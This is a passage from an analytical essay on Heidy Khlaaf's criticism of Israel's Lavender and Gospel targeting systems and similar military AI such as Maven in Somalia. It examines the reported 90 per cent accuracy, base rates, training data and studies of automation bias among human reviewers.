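# Heidy Khlaaf and the Technical and Ethical Criticism of Lavender and Similar AI Targeting Systems

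## What was reported about Lavender, and who is Heidy Khlaaf?

Lavender is a computer program that, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli military used in the Gaza Strip to estimate which residents were militants and could therefore be targeted in air strikes. The officers described its use in the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. Their account appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published on 3 April 2024 with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The Israeli military rejects much of this account and describes Lavender as a database.

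Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer by training, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research institute, and one of the best-known technical critics of this kind of software. She criticizes how often such systems err, how little evidence supports their users' accuracy claims, and how readily human reviewers accept their output.

As the officers describe it, Lavender is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends a decision, such as a target, for a person to approve or reject. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin (2025) classifies it this way in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in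 Gaza. By every account, a person approved each target there, however briefly. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack with autonomous drones on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones flew beyond their operators' control, guided by algorithms trained to find fuel canisters, and one exploded near people running for shelter, killing three.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive by the conflict-monitoring group Airwars and AI Now, gives a fictional example of how such approval might work. An army's software scores a town's residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone at 7 or above as an enemy fighter. A man called Christo scores 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the social media posts, phone contacts and camera sightings behind the score, skips some of them for lack of time, and confirms the score.

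### What the six officers described

All six officers had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets for assassination. +972 withholds their names and identifies some by an initial.

The process they described started with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The military gave the program information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program learned which characteristics, or "features", they shared. It then searched for those features in the rest of the population and rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A person whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target.

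Lavender's list of features is not public. The examples in +972's article come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that does not name Lavender. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. +972 identifies the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

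Four of the six officers said that the program marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer, B., said that this was the figure at the system's peak and that it changed all the time, depending on where the army set the threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, they attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began marking police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 figure is therefore the number of people above one particular threshold. It is a poor estimate of how many fighters Hamas had, and it does not show how many of those people the military bombed.

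The looseness may have started earlier, in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the data. A program trained on such examples will tend to pick out other people who communicate like civil servants.

The sources said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. +972 takes this to mean that one in ten people marked did not belong to the armed wing. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on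 each target at this stage, enough to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women.

The officers also described a fixed allowance for civilian deaths. One said the army permitted up to 20 for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. On several occasions the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Three officers said the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive ones. An unguided bomb could bring down a whole house on everyone inside.

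Some of these witnesses defended Lavender, which makes the core of the story harder to dismiss, because people who defend a practice have little motive to invent it. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that in war one accepts the margin of error.

Their accounts of the timing are less consistent. E. said that the army stopped bombing junior militants en masse after a week or two, but the sources said that approval to rely on Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the campaign, and one of them said that the whole list went into the tracking software a few weeks after that. A. said that the permissive casualty policy lasted for most of his service. The officers may have worked in different units and seen different periods of the campaign. These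 discrepancies make it hard to work out how many deaths followed from Lavender rather than from the general permissiveness of those weeks.

### The Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Two other Israeli systems appear in the same reporting, and a criticism of one does not automatically carry over to the next.

The Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures, whereas Lavender rates people. The Gospel is also much better documented, because the military has written about it on its own website. Brumfiel (2023) drew on those posts in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. He reported that Unit 8200 developed the Gospel, that it won an innovation award in 2020, and that it passes recommendations to a human analyst, who decides whether to send them to forces in the field. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting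 for the Israeli government, told NPR that the recommendations could also include individual fighters. He estimated that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, studied an early trial in 2021 and found a flaw in the training data, which had plenty of examples of targets but none of the candidates that analysts had rejected, because nobody had kept them.

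Where's Daddy? tracks people whose names officers have entered and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the home for bombing. The system does not determine who is a militant. One source told +972 that he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative when the pace of attacks dropped.

The systems worked in sequence, and a strike could go wrong at more than one point. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the military bombed that person at home with his family. This could happen even if Lavender had rated the phone's original owner correctly. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

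### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its fullest response to the Guardian. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a ...". It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, and said this was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and that it "outright rejects" the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told +972 that "auxiliary tools" assist officers, and denied that a kill list existed. UPI (2024) reported that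 on 7 April 2024 the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani again defended the software's role in collecting and analysing information before operations.

Much of this is compatible with much of what the officers said. A directive that requires independent checks is a rule, whereas the officers described what people did. A list of people ranked by probability is, almost by definition, not a list of confirmed operatives. The accounts do conflict over whether the military's tools try to predict who is a terrorist, and on that point there is evidence besides the officers' testimony. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Israeli media covered at the time, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads.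 "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he insisted that people take the final decisions. He does not seem to have called the tool Lavender, and the military's denial is in the present tense. Still, it is hard to see how such a tool does not try to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The military had also acknowledged in November 2023 "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", as the New Yorker recalled in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

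The numbers, however, all rest on anonymous testimony. The Guardian's report does not count as a second source for them because it drew on the same officers.

| Reported fact | Who vouches for it | The military's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza | Unnamed officers; the 2023 lecture describes a similar method | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
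| Some 37,000 people marked | Four officers | Denies that a kill list exists |
| 90 per cent accuracy in a sample of several hundred | Unnamed officers, including B. | Gave the Guardian no accuracy figure |
| About 20 seconds per review | B. | Says analysts must examine each target independently |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior target | One officer for each number | Says it assesses each strike individually |
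| Only unguided bombs for junior targets | Three officers | Says the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the Israeli military is more interested in speed than accuracy. It acknowledges, however, that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

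Ben Daniel (2026) continued +972's criticism on 30 November 2026, arguing in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His objection is to the purpose the software served, and it would hold even if the software rarely made mistakes. Khlaaf starts instead by asking whether the software works.

### Khlaaf's career and her idea of safety

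Khlaaf earned her doctorate at University College London in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. According to her AI Now Institute biography, she has audited the safety of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, under standards such as DO-178C, which governs aircraft software. Such work contributes to a "safety case", a documented, evidence-based argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

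From late 2020 to mid-2021, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. She then directed the AI assurance team at Trail of Bits, a security firm. She has been at AI Now since 2024, according to the Öko-Institut, a German research institute.

In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), an interview dated 18 March 2026, Khlaaf distinguished her discipline, safety engineering, from what AI companies now call "AI safety". Safety engineering, she said, deals with aeroplanes, nuclear plants and infrastructure, where failures put lives at risk, and studies how such systems actually fail. She said the companies use the word "safety" for hypothetical dangers from a future superintelligence, and she called this use "safety revisionism". In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* on 13 August 2026,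 she again drew the distinction, saying that she examines whether a system is reliable, accurate and fit for purpose, while the companies' frameworks assess whether it is autonomous, has intentions or is conscious.

This is a polemical sketch of the companies' work, and it is hard to square with her own time at OpenAI, where her job was to assess the risks of a product the company was about to sell. *Nature* quoted her in September 2026 as calling talk of human extinction "fear-mongering", but a reader can think she is wrong about superintelligence and right about Lavender. The burden of proof used in safety engineering does apply to targeting software. The people who want to field a system must show that it works in the conditions where they will use it, and critics do not have to prove that it fails.

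Khlaaf's most quoted remarks were about the Gospel, though later writing tends to attach them to Lavender. They appeared in Brumfiel's NPR report of 14 December 2023, when she was still at Trail of Bits and almost four months before the public had heard of Lavender. She told NPR that AI algorithms are "notoriously flawed", with high error rates in applications that require precision and safety, and that "imprecisely and biasedly automating targets is really not far from indiscriminate targeting". She also warned that investigators would be unable to trace a bad recommendation to a design decision for which anyone could be held responsible.

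"Mind the Gap", her paper with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker on the military use of commercial AI models, followed in 2024. By the time of the PBS interview, her main subject was the American war with Iran, and the accuracy figures she gave there came from American programmes. When Democracy Now! asked her about Gaza, she talked about language models that mistranslated intercepted Arabic, a different technology from a program that rates people. Since then, the AI Now Institute has listed an opinion article in *Nature* on 22 September 2026, comments to *WIRED* on 10 November and a BBC programme on autonomous weapons on 1 December.

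There is no published account of Khlaaf having access to the Gospel or Lavender. Her criticism of them is an inference from how similar software behaves elsewhere and from what the officers and the military have said publicly about the two systems.

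## What does a claim of 90 per cent accuracy show?

Khlaaf warns that automated targeting is close to indiscriminate, partly because AI systems have high error rates and partly because of how they reach their results. In Brumfiel's NPR report, she said these systems offer "statistical and probabilistic inferences and correlations from historical data", with no reasoning or factual evidence behind them.

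The point about correlation is true, but a correlation can still be strong evidence. An analyst who suspects a man because he keeps phoning known militants is relying on one too. A correlation stops being evidence when circumstances change and it no longer separates militants from everyone else. The features that +972 listed included frequent changes of phone and address. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. A new address can hardly have marked anyone out as a militant after that. Human Rights Watch also notes that people in conflict zones may change numbers or devices in an emergency. It is not public whether Lavender relied on these features at the time, or whether anyone retrained it.

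High error rates in other systems are a good reason to ask for evidence about a new one, but they do not show how often the new one is wrong. Some programs are wrong half the time and others almost never, depending on the task and the data. Intelligence staff are said to have found Lavender 90 per cent accurate in their sample, and the argument is better tested on that figure.

### Two ways to be right 90 per cent of the time

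"90 per cent accurate" may mean that 90 per cent of the people on the list were militants. This is precision, the share of the people a system marks who belong to the category it is meant to find. On a list of 37,000 names, 3,700 would then be false positives, people the system wrongly marked as targets.

The same words may also mean that the system gives the right answer for 90 per cent of militants and for 90 per cent of everyone else. That is far worse, because non-militants greatly outnumber militants. In an invented population of 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are militants, the base rate (the share of militants before anyone applies a system) is 6 per cent.

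| Invented population | Marked | Not marked | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Other men | 47,000 | 423,000 | 470,000 |
| Total | 74,000 | 426,000 | 500,000 |

The system finds 27,000 of the 30,000 militants, but it also marks 47,000 other men. Its precision is 27,000 out of 74,000, or about 36 per cent, so nearly two in three of the men on the list are there by mistake. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases.

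The officers' account supports the lower figure of 3,700. In that account, staff checked only people whom Lavender had already selected, which measures precision directly. The result already reflects the base rate, so applying the 36 per cent calculation to Lavender's reported figure would account for the base rate twice.

The size of the sample is also a minor concern. If staff checked 300 names at random and found 270 correct, the margin of error would be only about 3 percentage points either way. The number of wrong names would then be between about 2,600 and 4,800.

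Khlaaf's phrase about indiscriminate targeting is too strong as a description of the reported error rate. Picking men at random from the invented population would find a militant 6 per cent of the time. A list with 90 per cent precision is 15 times better than that, and even one with 36 per cent precision is 6 times better. Khlaaf made a similar leap in the PBS interview, when she put the average accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's target-detection programme, as low as 50 per cent and compared it to flipping a coin. That comparison works only when there are two equally likely answers. Software that searches hours of drone footage for a lorry and is right half the time is doing much better than chance, though it may still be nowhere near accurate enough to base a bombing on.

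RUSI's analysis makes a more defensible version of the claim, that a campaign could become effectively indiscriminate if the threshold were low enough. That description also fits the bombing better than the software. If the army did allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a strike could kill many more civilians than fighters even if Lavender never misidentified anyone.

### What counted as a correct answer

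The larger doubts concern what counted as correct. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, a wider category than membership of its armed wing, and a source told +972 that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used the same loose definition in their checks, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as correctly identified. If, for illustration, one in five of the "correct" names belonged to such people, only 72 per cent of the list would be fighters, and about 10,400 of the 37,000 would not be. Nobody outside the military knows the real proportion, and it could matter far more than the sampling error.

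In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for membership alone. Human Rights Watch argues that if similarly broad definitions shaped Lavender's training, its output would have the same bias. The closest thing to evidence that they did is the account of the source who described the civil defence workers.

Human Rights Watch believes the tool described in the 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre was either Lavender or one built on the same technology. It identified the training method from the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning". Ordinary training would use examples of both known militants and known civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning uses only known militants and a large group of people whom nobody has classified.

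Human Rights Watch says that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which is a bit unfair to a recognised technique. The method can work well if the known cases are a fair sample of all the cases. That is a strong assumption here, because the known militants are the ones Israeli intelligence had managed to find, and they may differ from the rest in exactly the habits that got them found. Without a set of confirmed civilians, developers also cannot simply count the program's false alarms. They have to check its output by hand afterwards, so their estimate of how often it is wrong depends heavily on one sample of a few hundred people.

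The Gospel had a similar gap in 2021, when its training data lacked the candidates that analysts had rejected. Those are probably the most useful examples, because they look like targets but aren't. Blaise Misztal, whose group documented the problem, told Brumfiel two years later that he hoped the military had fixed it. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, though it has less information about that system.

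The 10 per cent would also leave out the mistaken killings that B. attributed to phones changing hands, because a check at a desk can confirm that a file describes a militant without revealing who is carrying his phone that week.

A precision figure also applies only to a particular threshold, and B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets. A list of 20,000 people might be 90 per cent correct. If a lower threshold then added 10,000 people, of whom only 6,000 were militants, the whole list would still be 80 per cent correct, but four in ten of the names added to make up the shortage would be wrong.

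The National's *Data-driven deaths*, a summer 2025 investigation, reported that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. Chris Daniels, a former British army officer who works on machine learning and has Israeli military contacts, told the paper that officers might want 95 per cent for a low-value target and accept 60 per cent for a high-value one. His account is second-hand. A score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance that a person is a militant only if someone has checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score are militants, and no such check is public.

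The Israeli military told The National that Lavender was "a rules-based machine", that staff make sure its sources are accurate, and that it recommends whom an intelligence officer should look into. This conceded more than the military's earlier description of Lavender as just a database, but it addressed the system's inputs and gave no error rate for its recommendations. An Israeli source who works on AI and intelligence told the paper that people always make mistakes under the stress of combat, and called the idea that AI was killing lots of innocent people "fantastical".

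### What a safety engineer would ask for

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and her AI Now colleague Sarah Myers West set out the standard she would apply. They distinguish two kinds of engineering tests. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it does its intended job, in the place where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. A program can pass verification and still fail validation, for instance because its specification counts civil defence workers as militants.

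Both kinds of test need a risk threshold set in advance, meaning a limit on acceptable harm, which is separate from the score above which Lavender marks a person. Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of taking over that decision, and of replacing tests for a specific use with general benchmarks and vague promises about catastrophe.

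Khlaaf and West mostly criticise American AI laboratories, and their criticism only partly fits Lavender. According to the officers, the army, not a technology company, decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable. Starr's scheme also assumes that the people who bear the risk belong to the society that sets the limit, but the people of Gaza had no say in what the Israeli military would tolerate. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that setting any threshold means deciding "to whom safety is afforded", but they do not say how to decide this between enemies.

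For comparison, they print the "safety integrity levels" used in industry, which grade a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it fails when needed. The lowest grade permits between 1 and 10 failures in 100 demands, and the highest permits no more than 1 in 10,000. A wrong name on a list of suspects is a different sort of event from a stuck shutdown valve, so Lavender's 90 per cent can't simply be placed at the bottom of this scale. But the scale does show how unimpressive 90 per cent sounds to someone with Khlaaf's training.

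To validate Lavender, the military would have had to start with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "at this threshold, at least 99 per cent of the people marked are members of an armed wing". People who had not seen the ratings would then have had to judge a sample, using a definition of "member" that matches the law. They would have had to repeat this whenever the army changed the threshold or the population moved. Khlaaf and West add that engineers keep testing a system after deployment to make sure it still works. The officers, however, described a single check, which the army's own intelligence staff carried out.

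Khlaaf has criticised this sort of arrangement in the commercial world. In the PBS interview she said that AI companies selling to the Pentagon are often "grading their own homework". Her article in *Nature* on 22 September 2026 argues that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation and banking do. An army that builds a system, uses it and assesses its own results has the same conflict of interest.

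The obvious reply is that people choose the wrong targets too. Khlaaf and West reject the comparison with human performance. They argue that nobody judged reactors by whether they were safer than a person doing the same job, and that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failure and hard to predict. This is one of the weaker parts of their paper, at least as applied to targeting, because human analysts do choose targets. If analysts were wrong 20 per cent of the time and a program 10 per cent, the program would spare lives over the same number of strikes.

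But the number of strikes would rise, because software such as the Gospel suggests targets far faster than officers can. Analysts who are wrong about 20 per cent of 100 targets make 20 mistakes, while a program that is wrong about 10 per cent of 37,000 makes 3,700. There is also no published error rate for Israel's human analysts, so the claim that Lavender did better than people is unsupported too.

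RUSI's analysis accepts that AI could in principle improve targeting. Software can go through far more intelligence than any analyst, and a commander could insist on a high threshold and on confirmation from a separate source, such as an informant. The military would then have to feed the results of each strike back into the model, or the model would keep repeating its mistakes. RUSI saw no sign that the Israeli military was doing this, and it noted +972's claim that the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. If that is true, the army gave up one of its few ways to find out how often Lavender was wrong.

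### Two American cases

Khlaaf's favourite example of what happens without proper validation is a 2021 case involving a US Air Force targeting model. She told PBS that the Air Force thought the model was 90 per cent accurate, but in practice the figure was 25 per cent. Its accuracy fell when it was used in conditions different from those in which it had done well. The case is good evidence that an accuracy figure depends on the conditions as well as the system, and that it can fall very far when the conditions change. It is less useful as a guide to Lavender, because staff reportedly drew Lavender's sample from names that the program had picked during the war itself. Lavender's figure therefore at least partly reflected real conditions, for as long as those conditions lasted.

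A newer study, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by Airwars with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, examines deaths instead of test scores. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the Pentagon introduced the programme's image-recognition software there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures from The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

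| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 or so deaths reflect deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

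Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. At about the same time, officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without Maven.

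The comparison is between periods because nobody can compare strikes that used AI with those that did not. A US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) in March that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. Even the death toll is disputed. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

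The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in civilian harm from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The study's more careful finding, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, holds up, though it does not show that Maven increased harm. The finding counts against the claim that AI has already made targeting cleaner. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the Maven platform, made that kind of claim to Airwars and The Intercept, saying the technology was critical to protecting civilians.

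Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Even if Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Manson's book puts the detection accuracy of the earliest Maven models below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, but a model that found every vehicle would also have found this one, and it could not have identified the people inside.

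### The database of named fighters

In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that names members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and records which of them the military believes it has killed. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. Other estimates are higher. That summer, The National put the number of combatants at up to 20,000 out of more than 57,570 dead.

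The database is valuable because the numbers are the military's own, and they make it hard to argue that most of the dead were fighters whom Israel had identified. But the 17 per cent figure does not measure Lavender's precision, even roughly, because the total includes people who died in ground fighting, under shelling and in strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender. It also includes the families and neighbours of men whom the program had identified correctly. Even if every name on Lavender's list had been right, fighters would have made up less than 5 per cent of the dead if each strike had killed one militant and the full 20 civilians allowed.

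The database may also miss fighters whom the military killed without learning their names, which would make the true share higher than 17 per cent. A more serious problem for anyone trying to count mistakes is that a man wrongly classed as a militant and then killed could well appear in the database as a dead fighter. The names come from the same intelligence services that ran Lavender, and the overlap between the two lists is not public.

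## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Removing the wrong names from a list that contains thousands of them would make it much less harmful, but Khlaaf does not expect human reviewers to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. An automated identification system made errors, and the organisation using it habitually defaulted to the automatic settings.

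People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial in practice", because people under the pressure of war simply approve what the software recommends. If she is right, a model that is too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is also too unreliable for decision support.

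That inference depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose software recommends 1,000 people as targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers approve everyone, all 100 errors remain, as they would with an autonomous weapon. If reviewers catch 80 of the errors and keep all the correct names, 20 errors remain among 920 names, or about 2 per cent. An analyst may also have hours to check a name and a second source to consult, which a drone in its final approach does not. So a model can be unfit for an autonomous weapon and still be useful to an analyst.

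For Lavender as the officers described it, though, Khlaaf's inference very nearly holds. A 20-second check that the target is a man will catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. "Automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the officers said they had permission to skip the raw intelligence. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders, not bias in the individual operator. Teaching analysts to be more sceptical would not help much if their superiors did not want them to check the raw intelligence.

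### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time. After statistical adjustment, people with the least background in AI changed their answer on the algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, those with a middling background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to defer to it, although the differences are modest.

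Switching was sometimes the right choice, since some of the advice was correct. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) obtained much more alarming figures in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants saw eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and 67 per cent in an online one with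 423. In those cases, accuracy fell from an initial 72 per cent to 54 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

These are poor estimates of how often officers would defer to a targeting system, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to military procedure. Participants could not look at the evidence again, and they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100. The experiments are more informative about people who cannot check an answer, and an analyst who sees a score without the intelligence behind it is in much the same position.

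Kahn and colleagues ran the aircraft test again in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 original participants of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could work out the right answer from the picture. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

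The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). That is sensible if the testing was good, but it suggests that a reassuring accuracy figure, such as the 90 per cent reported for Lavender, can make reviewers less careful.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably inflated. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

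Cadets of about 22 are not yet experienced intelligence analysts. The study participants who most closely match the people who used Lavender are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, reproduced by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a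 single study with clear limits.

This study is the best evidence against Khlaaf's claim that people are prone to accept whatever AI recommends, and it comes from the military she criticises. It is weaker evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, because someone can be warier of software than of a colleague and still fail to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. The participants were also not approving dozens of real targets a day in the weeks after a massacre.

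Time pressure seems to matter a good deal. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and found that they relied more on facial-recognition software when they had less time. So Israeli personnel could well be sceptical of software in an experiment and still approve its recommendations with little scrutiny in a hurried campaign.

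Two other projects found little blind obedience. In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant mentioned blindly following a robot adviser, and researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre concluded from realistic simulations that people may not heed AI advice at all. But both projects concerned moral choices, and people who distrust a computer's moral advice may still trust it to match phones to their owners.

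### Errors before the review

A reviewer often sees only the end of a long process. In the fictional attack in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, the analyst who confirms Christo's score of 7 relies on the output of several earlier programs. One scanned satellite images and flagged a disused community centre because unmarked trucks were coming and going. Others tracked a phone to the building, translated a text message from it as "launching soon", and matched the phone to Christo. The analyst can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Later, software on a drone identifies crates and classes the four people loading them as "military-aged males" by their size and gait.

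If four such steps are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real steps are not independent, so the figure could range from 60 per cent, if no two steps ever failed on the same case, to 90 per cent, if they all failed on the same cases. These figures also count any error as a failure of the whole chain, though some errors make no difference and a later source may expose others.

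An early error is a greater danger for the reviewer because it changes how they interpret all the evidence that follows. Once the analyst believes that Christo wrote "launching soon", ordinary boxes look like munitions. The later evidence then seems to confirm the earlier evidence, although all of it rests on one bad translation.

Human review does sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation which found that software used by the Israeli military had confused an Arabic word for "payment" with one for a "payload", and that people had ended up on a target list before someone caught the error. But mistakes that nobody catches are much less likely to reach a journalist.

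### Volume, speed and the lawyers

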